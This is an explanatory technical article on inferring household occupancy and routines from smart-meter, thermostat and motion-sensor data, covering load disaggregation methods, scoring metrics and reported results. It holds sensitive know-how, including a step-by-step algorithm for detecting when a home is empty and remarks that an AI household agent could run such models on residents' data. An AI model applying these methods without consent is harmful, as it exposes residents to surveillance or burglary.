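# Inferring occupancy and household routines from coarse sensor data

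## What coarse sensors record and how guesses from them are scored

Occupancy inference means estimating from indirect signals whether anyone is in a building, or how many people are there. Activity recognition labels what a person is doing, such as cooking or sleeping. Neither needs a camera or a microphone. Electricity meters, thermostats and motion sensors produce only numbers and times, but these data reflect people's habits. Engineers at MIT began this kind of work in the early 1980s, when they found ways to distinguish a home's appliances using data from a single meter. Current uses include heating control and energy advice. An outsider can use the same methods to learn when a home is empty, and an AI system that holds months of such data can apply them without a specialist's help.

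### One morning in one home

This example is an invented weekday morning in a small flat. The meter records total power every second. The thermostat records the temperature and whether the heating is on, and a hall sensor records the time whenever something warm moves past. The appliance figures come from *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning* (Ombiro, 2026), which gives typical values for a public dataset of 20 British households.

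| Time | Meter | Thermostat | Hall sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 to 06:30 | 60 W, plus another 94 W about a third of the time | 16°C, heating off | Nothing |
| 06:30 | No change | Heating on | Nothing |
| 07:02 | Rises by 40 W | 17°C | Movement |
| 07:06 | Rises by 2,729 W for three minutes | 17°C | Nothing |
| 07:15 | Rises by 1,281 W for two minutes | 18°C | Nothing |
| 07:48 | Falls by 40 W | Heating off | Movement |
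| 10:00 to 11:10 | About 550 W extra, rising and falling | 17°C | Nothing |

A stranger with this table could reasonably infer that someone was up by about seven and made a hot drink. In Ombiro's data, a kettle draws around 2,700 W and runs for roughly ten minutes a day, so a three-minute burst of that size suggests a kettle. The 94 W load that switches on and off all night is probably a fridge.

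The stranger's later guesses are less certain. Movement in the hall at 07:48 followed by quiet fits a person leaving for work, but it also fits a person going back to bed, and a large cat could have triggered the sensor. The load at ten looks like a washing machine, which someone may have started by hand or set on a timer the night before. The heating came on at 06:30 because of a schedule, which shows only when somebody once expected to get up. The table does not show how many people live in the flat or who they are.

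### Loads and reading intervals

The meter's reading is an aggregate signal, the sum of many sources. In *Non-Intrusive Occupancy Monitoring using Smart Meters*, Chen, Barker and colleagues (2013) divide those sources into two groups. Background loads, such as refrigerators and heaters, run automatically. Interactive loads, such as lamps and kettles, are switched on or off by a person.

Only interactive loads reveal much about people, and they can use less electricity than background loads. On one day in a home that Chen and colleagues instrumented, background loads used 56% of the electricity and swung between 47 W and 1,413 W. Total power therefore doesn't reliably show whether anyone is home. Which loads count as interactive also depends on the household. In summer the residents often switched their air conditioning on when they came in and off when they left, so a load that would normally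 be background became a sign of presence.

How much of this survives depends on the reading interval, the time that one reading covers. Researchers tend to record very often. The six Swiss households in USI's *ECO dataset* have one reading per second, and the British data that Ombiro used have one about every eight seconds. Utility meters record much less often. Chen and colleagues give a range of one to fifteen minutes for smart meters. In Great Britain, the finest data a smart meter stores are half-hourly, and it can keep at least thirteen months of them, according to BEIS's *Review of the Data Access and Privacy Framework* (2018), a report from what was then the energy ministry. US smart meters record at least hourly. They made up about 73% of American residential meters in 2022, according to EIA's *How many smart meters are installed in the United States*, a page from the federal energy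 statistics agency. As a rule of thumb, research meters take a reading every second and utility meters every 15 or 30 minutes.

The data a meter stores can differ from the data that leaves the home. According to Smart Energy GB, which promotes the British meters, readings go to the supplier half-hourly, daily or in some cases monthly. Under rules set out by Ofgem (2022), the British energy regulator, new household customers share half-hourly data by default and may opt out to daily. BEIS notes that a device the customer pairs with the meter can receive readings in near real time. An app or a household agent (an AI system that reads home data, remembers it and acts on someone's behalf) could in principle use such a device to get a much finer record than the supplier has.

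For the invented morning, a half-hourly meter would reduce everything between 07:00 and 07:30 to a single figure of about 0.24 kilowatt-hours, compared with 0.05 for a half-hour in the night. The stranger could still see that something happened, but couldn't identify the kettle or the microwave, because an extra 400 W appliance running steadily for the whole half-hour would have given the same figure.

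### From a reading to a person

Everything a stranger might want to know lies some way from the readings themselves. The inference runs in a chain:

1. **Reading:** total power was 2,829 W at 07:06.
2. **Event:** a kettle went on.
3. **Presence or activity:** someone is up and making a drink.
4. **Routine:** on weekdays someone gets up at seven, and the home is empty from eight until six.
5. **Personal attribute:** the resident has a job and lives alone.

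Inferring an event from a reading assumes that the size and shape of a load identify it, though a fan heater can draw as much power as a kettle. Inferring presence from an event assumes that a person caused it, but a washing machine can run on a timer. Inferring that a home is empty because no events are recorded fails when someone is reading in bed. In the home where Chen and colleagues counted physical interactions over 71 days, the residents averaged about ten for every hour that someone was home, so a long daytime gap between interactions is informative there. A gap at night is much less informative because people are asleep.

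A routine is a recurring pattern of presence and activity, learned over days or weeks, that allows prediction. Predicting from it means assuming that next week will resemble the last few. The final step, inferring a personal attribute, needs an assumption from outside the data. A flat that is empty from eight until six might belong to an office worker, a student or someone who spends the day looking after a parent, and another year of meter readings would not show which.

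Errors accumulate along the chain. If each of the four steps were right nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would be right only about 66% of the time. Repeated observations can reduce error. Suppose a home is empty at nine in the morning every weekday, and a method judges this correctly on 85% of weekdays. Over twenty weekdays, with independent errors, the chance that most of the judgements are right is above 99.9%. So a method that is unreliable for a single morning can be quite reliable about the usual pattern. Repetition does not help when the same mistake recurs, as when a washing machine that runs on a timer at ten every day is taken each time for a person at home.

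Kurze and Becker (2024), in *Simplications*, argue that sensors for light, temperature, humidity and motion are often "simple" only in a technical sense. They say the data capture people's presence, arrivals and departures, typical activities, bad habits and health. They add that such data can be sensitive even without AI or data experts, because family members can use them to watch each other. This is a position paper for a research project, so it supports the claim that people draw such conclusions from sensor data, but it does not measure how often those conclusions are correct.

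### Keeping score

Scoring requires ground truth, an independent record of what happened. Chen and colleagues used the residents' phones, checking their location every 30 seconds and counting anyone within 500 metres as at home. In the USI data, residents marked their presence on a tablet computer, and some homes also had a motion sensor. Both methods can be wrong, because the 500-metre rule can count someone at a corner shop as home, and people forget to press buttons on the tablet. Appliance records also contain errors. Ombiro found and corrected five incorrect or missing labels for kettles and microwaves, and also found a "fridge" that drew about 1,000 W and ran for 0.22% of the time, a pattern that doesn't fit a fridge.

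With ground truth in hand, each time slot falls into one of four boxes. Here is an example with 100 slots, of which 75 are occupied:

| | Method answers "occupied" | Method answers "empty" |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone is home (75)** | 65 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| **Nobody is home (25)** | 5 false positives (FP) | 20 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of all slots that the method gets right, here (65 + 20) / 100, or 85%. The base rate, meaning how common a state is before anyone looks at the data, is 75% for "occupied". The method is therefore only 10 percentage points more accurate than a person who ignores the meter and always answers "home", though that person never detects an absence. A 75% base rate is realistic, since a home in Chen and colleagues' study was occupied 74.61% of the time in one test week.

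Rare events make the problem worse. Two of Ombiro's models, given only basic features, never detected the microwave. Both were still 99.6% accurate, because a microwave is nearly always off.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this. It runs from -1 to 1 and uses all four boxes:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

For the example, the numerator is 65 × 20 − 5 × 10 = 1,250. The denominator is √(70 × 75 × 25 × 30), about 1,984, so the MCC is about 0.63. A score of 1 means no errors, and 0 means no better than guessing. For the person who always answers "home", the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the MCC is undefined and by convention counts as 0.

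Many studies report a different score, F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "occupied" answers that are right) and recall (the share of occupied slots that the method finds). F1 leaves out true negatives. This matters little when the state of interest is rare, like a running microwave, but when the state is common, always guessing it earns a high score. In the example, the method has an F1 of 0.90, and always answering "home" gets 0.86.

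Farjadnia, Eshkofti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizability of Learning-based Occupancy Detection in Residential Buildings (extended version)*, tested several models on room-sensor data from a student apartment in Stockholm. When they removed the carbon dioxide readings, one model had a recall of 100%, with precision and accuracy both at 60.32%, which is only possible if it answered "occupied" every time. Its F1 was still 0.75, higher than the 0.71 of a simpler model that detected absences and was right 71% of the time.

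No single score shows which mistakes matter to the person using the result. In the worked example, the method labels 30 slots "empty" and is right about 20 of them. A heating system that switched off in response would do so while someone was home one time in three. In a home where somebody is in for 95 slots out of 100, the same method with the same error rates would have a slightly higher accuracy of 86%, but only about a quarter of its "empty" labels would be right, and its MCC would fall to 0.39. So even MCC figures are hard to compare between two homes if the residents of one are home much more than those of the other.

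### Whose labels a method needs

A score also depends on which labels, or readings paired with ground truth, the method learned from. Most methods use labels from the home where they are tested or from other homes, while some use none.

Labels from the home itself usually give the best results, but someone has to collect them. A householder can, or a researcher with the householder's consent, but an outsider ordinarily cannot. A company that already holds both a household's meter readings and its phone locations is an exception. Chen and colleagues used phone locations as ground truth, so such a company has labels without asking anyone to record them.

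Training a model on other homes avoids the need for access to the target home, but the model tends to perform worse there. Ombiro tested models first on readings from the houses used for training, then on new houses. The combined F1 for five appliances fell from 0.548 to 0.447. For the dishwasher it fell from 0.512 to 0.224, plausibly because the models had learned when particular families run theirs. The choice of test houses explained about six times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of model, so an average over many homes is a poor guide to any one of them. Farjadnia and colleagues saw a similar drop when they applied their models to a different apartment in the same building. The accuracy of logistic regression, a simple statistical model, fell from 84% to 71%.

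Newer systems are designed to close this gap. *Ask for Any Appliance* (2026) presents a single model that can be asked in words for a given appliance. On houses and periods excluded from its training, it performed nearly as well as the best of seven appliance-specific models. *DomusFM* (2026) does something comparable for smart-home sensor events, although it is still fine-tuned on a limited number of labelled examples.

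Methods without labels rely on assumptions instead. Chen and colleagues estimated a home's electricity use when empty from its use the previous night, and classified the home as occupied whenever daytime use exceeded that level. This approach needs only meter data and suits households that sleep at night, though they acknowledge that part of it may fail where everyone works night shifts. *Exploring zero-training algorithms for occupancy detection based on smart meter measurements* (2018) develops further methods of this type, and CITRIS's *What Does Your Smart Meter Know About You?* (2017) describes work at Berkeley that detected occupancy "without any initial information from a homeowner".

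For an outsider, then, the main obstacle to guessing when a home is empty is getting the readings. The guess is still possible without labels, but it will be worse. Identifying the appliances in use is harder, and for that an outsider has to rely on a model trained on data from other homes.

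## Separating total electricity use into appliances

Non-intrusive load monitoring (NILM), also called energy disaggregation, estimates the use of individual appliances from a building's total electricity signal. It is called "non-intrusive" because it doesn't require someone to enter the building and fit a meter to every socket. Electricity suppliers use NILM to show customers how much their heating or car charging costs. The results can still be intrusive, because they also record when a household uses its kettle, shower and washing machine.

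### One equation, many unknowns

Petralia and Charpentier (2025), in *NILMFormer*, write the problem as a sum:

$$x(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i(t) + \epsilon(t)$$

Here x(t) is the total power at time t, a_i(t) is the power of appliance i, N is the number of appliances and ε(t) is measurement error. The meter measures x(t). The appliance powers and the error are unknown, and an outsider usually doesn't know N either.

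A reading of a home's total power gives one equation with an unknown for each appliance, so it has no unique solution. Suppose a home has 20 appliances, each either off or drawing a fixed, known power. They have 2^20 (1,048,576) on/off combinations. If the appliances together draw at most 10,000 W, the meter can show only about 10,000 different whole-watt totals, so on average about a hundred combinations share each total. A rise of 2,000 W may be one kettle, or a 1,200 W toaster and an 800 W coffee maker that started together.

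Separating the load is harder in real homes because much of it comes from things nobody has listed. *Ask for Any Appliance*, published in September 2026, reports that labelled appliances account for only 6.2% of total power in REFIT, the British dataset that Ombiro also used. The remaining load averages 459 W, about the same as five fridges running at once.

Every NILM method therefore adds assumptions to the equation. The simplest early approach, combinatorial optimisation, assumes only that each appliance's typical power draw is known, and picks the combination of appliances whose total is closest to each reading. Because it treats each reading separately, its estimate can switch from the kettle to the toaster and coffee maker and back within a few seconds. Later methods also use patterns over time.

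### Hart's method

George Hart, Ed Kern and Fred Schweppe developed nonintrusive load monitoring (NILM) at MIT in the early 1980s, with funding from the Electric Power Research Institute. They looked at changes in total power instead of its level. Two appliances seldom switch on or off in the same second, so most changes come from one appliance.

The method is easiest to follow on a short invented series. The readings are one minute apart to keep the table small, but the method works much better in practice with a reading every second.

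| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power (W) | 60 | 61 | 155 | 154 | 2,156 | 2,214 | 2,215 | 213 | 214 | 119 | 120 | 61 |

1. **Detect steps.** Subtract each reading from the next and ignore changes under, say, 20 W. Six steps remain: +94 W at minute 2, +2,002 W at minute 4, +58 W at minute 5, −2,002 W at minute 7, −95 W at minute 9 and −59 W at minute 11.
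2. **Cluster them.** Group the steps by size, ignoring the sign. This gives three groups, at about 59 W, 94 W and 2,002 W. After a few weeks each group would contain many steps, and its usual size and spread would be clear.
3. **Match "on" with "off".** Pair each rise with the next fall of about the same size. The 94 W device ran from minute 2 to minute 9, the 2,002 W device from minute 4 to minute 7, and the 58 W device from minute 5 to minute 11.
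4. **Name the appliance.** Compare each device with known ones. As in the invented morning, the 94 W device is probably a fridge and the 2,002 W device a kettle. The 58 W device could be a lamp, but a fan would fit equally well.

Matching resolves some of the ambiguity in the equation. If the toaster and the coffee maker start together, their combined rise looks like a kettle. If they stop separately, a fall of 1,200 W followed a few minutes later by a fall of 800 W shows that there were two devices. If they also stop together, the method records a kettle.

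Hart's equipment also measured reactive power, which flows back and forth between the supply and a device without doing useful work. Motors draw a good deal of it and simple heaters almost none, so a motor and a heater of the same wattage fall into different clusters. Household smart meters typically report only average real power, as Petralia and Charpentier point out, so most current work does not use reactive power.

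A dishwasher switches heaters and pumps on and off through its cycle, so the method models it as a finite-state machine, a list of stages and the permitted moves between them. The method has more trouble with loads that change gradually, such as a dimmed light or a variable-speed heat pump, because they produce no clear step in power. It can also miss the drop in power when an appliance switches off, so a lamp may appear in the record as on for days.

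### Factorial hidden Markov models

Hart's method decides step by step. A hidden Markov model judges a whole sequence of readings at once. It represents an appliance as always being in one of a few states, such as off, heating or spinning, which nobody observes directly. Each state has a typical power, and each possible move between states has a probability. A factorial hidden Markov model runs one of these chains for every appliance side by side, and the meter sees only their sum. The probability of a candidate history s together with the readings x is

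$$P(x, s) = \prod_t \mathcal{N}\Big(x_t;\ \sum_i \mu_{i,s_{i,t}},\ \sigma^2\Big) \prod_i P(s_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t-1})$$

In this formula, s_{i,t} is the state of appliance i at reading t, μ is the typical power in that state, and 𝒩 is a bell curve with variance σ². The bell curve gives a high value when the typical powers add up to the reading. The remaining terms are higher for histories in which appliances switch as often as they usually do. Software then searches for the most probable history.

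The 2,000 W rise in the earlier example fits a kettle as well as it fits a toaster and coffee maker starting together. The probabilities here are invented: in any given minute, the kettle comes on with probability 1 in 200, the toaster 1 in 500 and the coffee maker 1 in 400. A model that assumes the appliances switch on independently gives the toaster and coffee maker a 1 in 200,000 chance of starting together, making the kettle 1,000 times more likely. People making breakfast often start several things at once, so the true ratio is much smaller.

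Exact inference in a factorial hidden Markov model also takes a lot of computation. Twenty on/off appliances have about a million joint states, and the software would have to consider moves from each state to every other at each reading, so researchers use approximations. Newer methods perform better. In the comparison in *Ask for Any Appliance*, a factorial hidden Markov model scored an F1 of 0.35 for detecting appliance events, while the best neural network scored 0.57.

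### Neural networks

Kelly and Knottenbelt introduced deep learning to NILM in 2015. A neural network learns from homes where researchers recorded both total power and the power of individual appliances, so nobody has to specify an appliance's states or switching probabilities. The common "sequence-to-point" design takes a window of total power and estimates one appliance's power at the middle of that window, then moves the window forward by one reading to estimate the next point. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the measured appliance power. "Sequence-to-sequence" networks estimate every point in the window at once, which takes much less computing on long records.

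*Lightweight and Scalable Transfer Learning Framework for Load Disaggregation* (Garcia-Marrero, Petrone and Monmasson, 2026) uses windows of 599 readings taken eight seconds apart. Each window covers about 80 minutes, long enough to hold most of a dishwasher cycle. A network can pick up patterns that step detection misses, including the order of a washing machine's stages. It can also learn habits that hold only in the households used for training.

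This is why many older scores are a poor guide to what an outsider could do. Ombiro lists published F1 scores from 0.53 to 0.98 for non-neural methods. The 0.98 came from one house, with high-frequency measurements and with training and testing on consecutive days. Deep-learning papers on REFIT reported scores between 0.78 and 0.91. When Ombiro trained a fairly simple neural network on REFIT and tested it only on unseen houses, it scored 0.50, even with a decision threshold tuned on separate houses.

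### Results in unseen homes, 2025 and 2026

Petralia and Charpentier's NILMFormer is a transformer, a neural network that weighs every part of its input against every other part. When electric heating comes on, total electricity use rises by kilowatts, so the same dishwasher cycle appears at a quite different level. To correct for this, NILMFormer subtracts the average of each time window and divides by its standard deviation, which preserves the shape of the signal. The network receives those two numbers separately, because wattage is often all that distinguishes two appliances with similar shapes. It also receives the time and date.

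Petralia and Charpentier tested NILMFormer on houses that they had kept out of training. Their main score is the matching ratio, which compares estimated power ŷ with true power y:

$$\text{MR} = \frac{\sum_t \min(\hat{y}_t, y_t)}{\sum_t \max(\hat{y}_t, y_t)}$$

A perfect estimate scores 1. With one-minute readings and windows of 128 readings, estimates for the kettle scored 0.71 in a house from UK-DALE, a British dataset of five homes, and 0.52 in houses from REFIT. Estimates for the microwave scored only 0.14 in the UK-DALE house and 0.11 in the REFIT houses. Estimates for large equipment scored well even with long intervals between readings, reaching 0.69 for water heaters with ten-minute readings and 0.62 for electric car chargers with half-hourly readings.

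EDF, the French electricity supplier where Petralia and Charpentier work, already runs this system weekly on data from about 3.6 million customers who have consented to the analysis. French meters record electricity use every half hour, and one run for all of these customers takes about 11 hours.

Two other 2026 studies report F1 scores that can be cautiously compared with Ombiro's. Peeris, Thennakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Low-Frequency Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Karhunen-Loève Feature Distillation*, compared five neural networks, including NILMFormer, on a house left out of training. Garcia-Marrero and colleagues trained one network on REFIT, then gave it seven days of labelled data from a new home. The table shows both studies' results for UK-DALE houses alongside Ombiro's for REFIT.

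| Test | Reading interval | Fridge | Kettle | Washing machine | Dishwasher | Microwave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ombiro, non-neural models | 8 s | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Ombiro, tuned neural network | 8 s | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Peeris and colleagues, NILMFormer | 10 s | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Peeris and colleagues, their own network | 10 s | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
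| Garcia-Marrero and colleagues, after seven days of labels | 8 s | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The fridge scores seem to differ mainly because the studies obtained the total differently. Peeris and colleagues used the sum of their five target appliances' readings as the meter signal, so they had to separate the fridge from only four other appliances. Ombiro had to separate it from everything else in the house, as an outsider with a real meter would. The Peeris study is more useful as evidence that the analysis needs very little hardware, since its own network has 31,009 parameters and processes 1,000 readings in under three milliseconds on one processor thread.

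Labels from the home itself make a large difference for dishwashers and washing machines, whose cycles vary between models. With just one day of labels, Garcia-Marrero and colleagues' average F1 in the same house fell only from 0.68 to 0.66, although that day contained just one dishwasher run and one washing machine run. Adapting the network to an appliance took about a minute on two processor cores. In one American house, F1 for the dishwasher was only 0.08 even with seven days of labels, but the house had few dishwasher runs, which makes F1 unstable.

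A supplier can also train a model without metering any appliances. Metering a few dozen households costs several hundred thousand euros, according to Petralia, Boniol and colleagues (2025) in *Few Labels are all you need*. Their method needs only one label for a long stretch of readings, for whether the appliance ran at some point. They train a classifier to predict this label, then take the parts of the stretch that pushed the prediction towards "yes" as the times of use. In unseen houses this gave an F1 of 0.89 for electric showers, 0.70 to 0.76 for kettles and 0.74 for car charging with half-hourly readings. Microwaves scored 0.16 at best and washing machines 0.14. They also trained a version using only whether each household owned the appliance, which a questionnaire can establish.

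### Asking for an appliance in words

Most of these systems need a separate network for each appliance. The model in *Ask for Any Appliance* instead takes the appliance's name and a short description as part of its input. A frozen language model turns the description into a list of numbers, and a small network separates the appliance's electricity use from the total. The small network was trained on 645,000 sequences of power readings from seven public datasets, with intervals between readings ranging from one second to one minute. Its outputs include the probability that the appliance is on and the power it draws if it is on.

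Across three datasets, the model detected events with an F1 of 0.56. But for two of them, the test data came from later periods in houses the model had trained on. Only the REFIT test used entirely new houses, and there the F1 was 0.32. It fell to 0.23 when all REFIT data was removed from training.

The researchers also ran a zero-shot test, removing one appliance at a time from training and then asking the model to detect it. They scored the results by average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. From a description alone, the model scored 0.13 for the microwave, slightly better than chance. Ten example recordings from other homes raised this to 0.21. For the dishwasher, the score stayed near 0.06 even with ten examples. A microwave burst typically lasts about a minute and fits inside one example. A dishwasher cycle in REFIT lasts over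 an hour, so each example contains only a fragment, which may look like several other machines.

The model is much worse at estimating how much energy appliances use than when they run. On the main test, it predicted about two and a half times the energy the appliances used. That would be a serious fault in a billing tool, but it matters less for inferring when a household cooks.

Another approach is to prompt a general language model with the readings themselves, but there is little evidence on how well this works. Recent work has used language models to guide disaggregation. Based on that work, *Ask for Any Appliance* concludes that language is good for specifying which appliance is wanted but cannot by itself separate electrically similar appliances. Its own comparison includes no general language model, but the conclusion is plausible, since "brief, high-power bursts" describes both a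 microwave and a toaster. A better option for a language model that can run code is to run a specialised network on the household's data, which should give results about as good as that network's. The code for NILMFormer and for the method in *Few Labels are all you need* is public.

### Why a shower is easier to find than a lamp

How easily an appliance can be separated from the total depends first on how much power it draws. An electric shower draws around 8,000 W, far more than all the unlisted appliances in a typical home. An LED lamp draws perhaps 10 W, less than the normal fluctuation in the total when a fridge and a few chargers are running. Televisions and computers draw more than a lamp, but their power changes with the picture or the task, so they don't produce a fixed step in the total.

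Distinctiveness also matters. The microwave draws well over 1,000 W but has the lowest score in three of the five rows of the table. Microwaves run briefly and rarely, so there are few examples to train a network on, and other kitchen appliances produce similar bursts. An electric shower, or a car that charges for hours at constant power, is easier to identify because few other appliances resemble it.

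Regular cycles help because they provide many examples and a predictable pattern to check against. In REFIT, a fridge is on for about a third of the time, throughout the day and year. Even so, the fridge was the only appliance for which an older network beat NILMFormer. Petralia and Charpentier attribute this to their normalisation step, which makes a constant low load harder to isolate.

Several of the loads that NILM recovers best, such as water heaters and fridges, are background loads. Lamps and televisions are more informative about people but are among the hardest to recover, and disaggregation has so far not worked well for occupancy detection. Kettles and showers are useful exceptions, because they draw a lot of power and somebody has to turn them on. The published scores also leave out most of the difficult cases, because the standard test set, the five appliances in the table, contains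 no lamp, television or computer.

### From appliances to activities

Inferring behaviour from estimated power takes a few more rules. The first sets a threshold for counting an appliance as on. The next rules clean up the resulting runs. When Garcia-Marrero and colleagues prepared their labels, they deleted any run shorter than 60 seconds and joined runs less than five minutes apart. These rules suit a dishwasher, but they would erase many uses of a microwave. A last rule links appliances to activities. For example, a hob that is on for at least ten minutes between five and nine in the evening counts as cooking dinner.

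How reliably an appliance's electricity use reveals what people are doing depends on the appliance. An electric shower that runs for six minutes is good evidence that someone is washing, because people don't put showers on a timer. The number of showers a day is also a clue to how many people live there. A running washing machine shows that somebody loaded it, possibly hours earlier. An electric hob indicates cooking, but meals cooked on a gas hob leave almost no electrical trace and cold meals leave none. A television may be on when the room is empty or the viewer is asleep.

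Errors in the appliance record pass into the activity record. For kettles in unseen houses, Ombiro's non-neural model had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.37. The kettle was off for about half of the time the model marked as "kettle on", and the model missed nearly two-thirds of the real kettle time. A single detection is therefore weak evidence that someone made tea at 07:06 on a particular Tuesday, but a month of detections could still reveal the habit.

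A home's total electricity signal may reveal more than household chores. In *On the Non-Intrusive Extraction of Residents’ Privacy and Security Sensitive Information*, Schirmer and Mporas examined occupancy, television viewing, social and economic status, and health, and concluded that others can extract information about all four from this signal.

Their evidence on appliances comes from an easy setting. They trained two neural networks on the first half of the data from one American house and tested them on the second half. Average F1 was about 0.97, and even lighting scored around 0.9. Someone with labels from the target home might achieve similar scores if the appliances stay the same. These scores are a poor guide to performance in a stranger's home, and Ombiro's are a better one.

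Schirmer and Mporas also used half-hourly data from 700 London households to predict each home's electricity consumption up to a day ahead. For forecasts more than 20 hours ahead, the error reached 5% when they used only the home's own history, but stayed below 2% when they added other households' consumption, with or without socioeconomic data. They suggest that someone could use predicted periods of low consumption to infer when a home will be empty. The forecast errors do not measure how often that inference would be right, and a household also uses little power when everyone is asleep.

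Electricity data can sometimes reveal what people are watching, because many televisions draw more power for bright scenes than for dark ones, so a programme produces a pattern in the set's consumption. Elastic matching compares that pattern with reference recordings, stretching or compressing time slightly to find the best fit. Earlier researchers applied it both to a separately metered television and to a whole home's signal. The method needs frequent readings and a reference recording of the right programme, and the television's small fluctuations must be detectable while other appliances are running. It doesn't work with a half-hourly meter, which averages the scenes together.

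## Detecting from electricity use whether anyone is home

A home's total electricity use can indicate whether anyone is there, without identifying individual appliances. People switch things on, so an occupied home tends to use more power than an empty one, and its power use tends to vary more from minute to minute.

It is hard to decide how much power use indicates that someone is home. A large house with an electric water heater may use more when empty than a small flat uses at dinner time, so one threshold can't serve every home. Chen and colleagues first used training data to set a fixed threshold for each home, but these stopped working over longer periods because the weather and the residents kept changing which background loads were running. They then set a new threshold each day from the home's own readings the night before.

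### The previous night as a model of an empty home

The algorithm assumes that people who are asleep use electricity much as people who are out do, which is to say hardly at all beyond the background loads. With one-minute readings, it works like this:

1. For each minute, take the last 15 readings and calculate their mean, their standard deviation and their range (the highest minus the lowest).
2. Find the highest value that each of these three measures reached between 1 and 4 a.m. Those values are the day's thresholds.
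3. Record an event whenever a measure exceeds its threshold.
4. If two events from the same measure are within 60 minutes of each other, count all the time between them as occupied.
5. Combine the three measures, counting the home as occupied whenever at least one of them does.
6. For the night, look at the evening before. If someone was home then, assume that someone is home until morning.

The mean, standard deviation and range reflect different behaviour. A television and a few lights left on for an hour raise the mean. Frequently switching appliances on and off raises the standard deviation even if the mean barely changes, and one short use of a kettle is enough to raise the range.

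In the hypothetical flat described earlier, only the fridge and 60 W of other background load run at night, so the threshold for the mean is at most 154 W and the threshold for the range is 94 W. The kettle at 07:06 raises the 15-minute mean above 600 W and the range above 2,700 W, and the microwave keeps both high until about 07:30. The algorithm then labels the flat empty until 10:00, when the washing machine starts, and occupied until nearly 11:30. If the resident left at 07:48 and the machine was on a timer, the algorithm wrongly labelled the flat empty for the last quarter of an hour before the resident left, and wrongly labelled it occupied for almost an hour and a half while the machine ran.

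### Two homes and three weeks

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm in two homes in Massachusetts. They published the shares of time that were true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The MCCs and the last two columns of this table follow from those shares.

| Week | Accuracy of always answering "home" | Accuracy of the algorithm | MCC | "Occupied" labels that were right | "Empty" labels that were right |
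|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home B, summer | 74.6% | 90.6% | 0.79 | 99% | 74% |
| Home A, summer | 83.7% | 79.1% | 0.43 | 94% | 42% |
| Home A, spring | 75.3% | 73.3% | 0.48 | 94% | 48% |

The algorithm worked well in Home B. The mean alone gave 78.3% accuracy, and adding the other two measures cut the share of the week in which the algorithm missed someone's presence from 21% to 8.5%.

In Home A the algorithm was less accurate than always answering "home", in both spring and summer. But in the spring week it recognised 86% of the time when the home was empty, while always answering "home" recognises none. Chen and colleagues raised the summer accuracy in Home A to 90.4% by using each measure's night-time average as the threshold instead of its maximum. They knew the average worked better only because they had ground truth to compare with. An outsider would have had no way to tell which threshold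 gives a good detector and which gives a poor one.

### Whether separating the appliances first helps

Only interactive loads, the ones people control, show that someone is home, so Chen and colleagues tried separating them from the total before looking for activity. They used a factorial hidden Markov model to estimate the interactive load in Home A for a week, and counted any change above 30 W in it as an event. With the standard 60-minute clustering, this method labelled the home occupied 100% of the time.

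The model worked for loads that run in regular cycles but not for lights and other small, irregular loads, and it produced many changes in the "interactive" load that no person had caused. Clustering made this much worse. The clustering rule bridges the gaps between events to cover times when somebody is home but not touching anything, but it also bridges the gaps between false events. Seven evenly spaced false events are enough to make a home appear occupied throughout an eight-hour absence.

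A shorter clustering time helped only a little. At 30 minutes the accuracy was 79.7%, one percentage point above always answering "home" in that week, and at 15 minutes it fell to 74.2%. These figures are probably too high, because Chen and colleagues tested the model on the same data they used to train it.

A less ambitious kind of disaggregation works better. Batra, Baijal and colleagues (2015), in *How good is good enough?*, used Hart's step detection to find events, then deleted those that looked like background loads because they recurred regularly or also happened at night. They did not try to identify the remaining events. They paired rises with falls of similar size and counted the home as occupied between pairs that were close together in time. On the Swiss ECO data, their method was 8% more accurate than Chen's algorithm in summer and 30% more accurate in winter.

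Those gains are smaller than they sound because Chen's algorithm was easy to beat. In Batra and colleagues' test, it labelled the Swiss homes mostly empty, although they were occupied most of the time. Still, the result is consistent with the failure of the fuller method. A fridge's electricity use is easy to recognise and reveals little about whether anyone is home, so removing it loses little information and eliminates a source of confusion. Trying to identify the lamps as well adds more errors than it removes.

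Disaggregation could improve occupancy inference if it got better at identifying small, irregular loads. Researchers are still working on combining the two. In *A cascaded deep learning framework for simultaneous non-intrusive load and occupancy monitoring*, Mahmud, Houchati and colleagues (2025) infer appliance use and occupancy together from the same meter data.

### Training on a home's own labels

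A researcher can train a classifier on labelled days to recognise when a home is empty, rather than assuming what an empty home's electricity use looks like. Kleiminger, Beckel and Santini (2015) did this in *Household occupancy monitoring using electricity meters*, with five of the Swiss homes. They divided the day into 15-minute slots and calculated 35 features for each slot from the one-second readings. They trained each home's classifiers on that home's labels and reported accuracies between 83% and 94%.

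The range is less impressive when compared with the base rates. Liang and Wang (2023) prepared a version of the same data in *Hybrid Transformer-RNN Architecture for Household Occupancy Detection Using Low-Resolution Smart Meter Data*. In that version, three of the five homes were occupied between 71% and 77% of the time, and the other two 89% and 92%. Always answering "home" would therefore be about 90% accurate in those two homes, where Kleiminger and colleagues' classifiers barely beat the base rate or failed to.

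Accuracy can be misleading, as two invented homes show. The first is occupied for 92 of 100 time slots. A classifier that finds three of the eight empty slots and wrongly marks one occupied slot as empty is 94% accurate, with a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.50. The second home is occupied for 71 of 100 slots. A classifier that finds 19 of the 29 empty slots and wrongly marks seven occupied slots as empty is only 83% accurate, but its MCC is 0.58. The second classifier finds a much larger share of the absences despite its lower accuracy.

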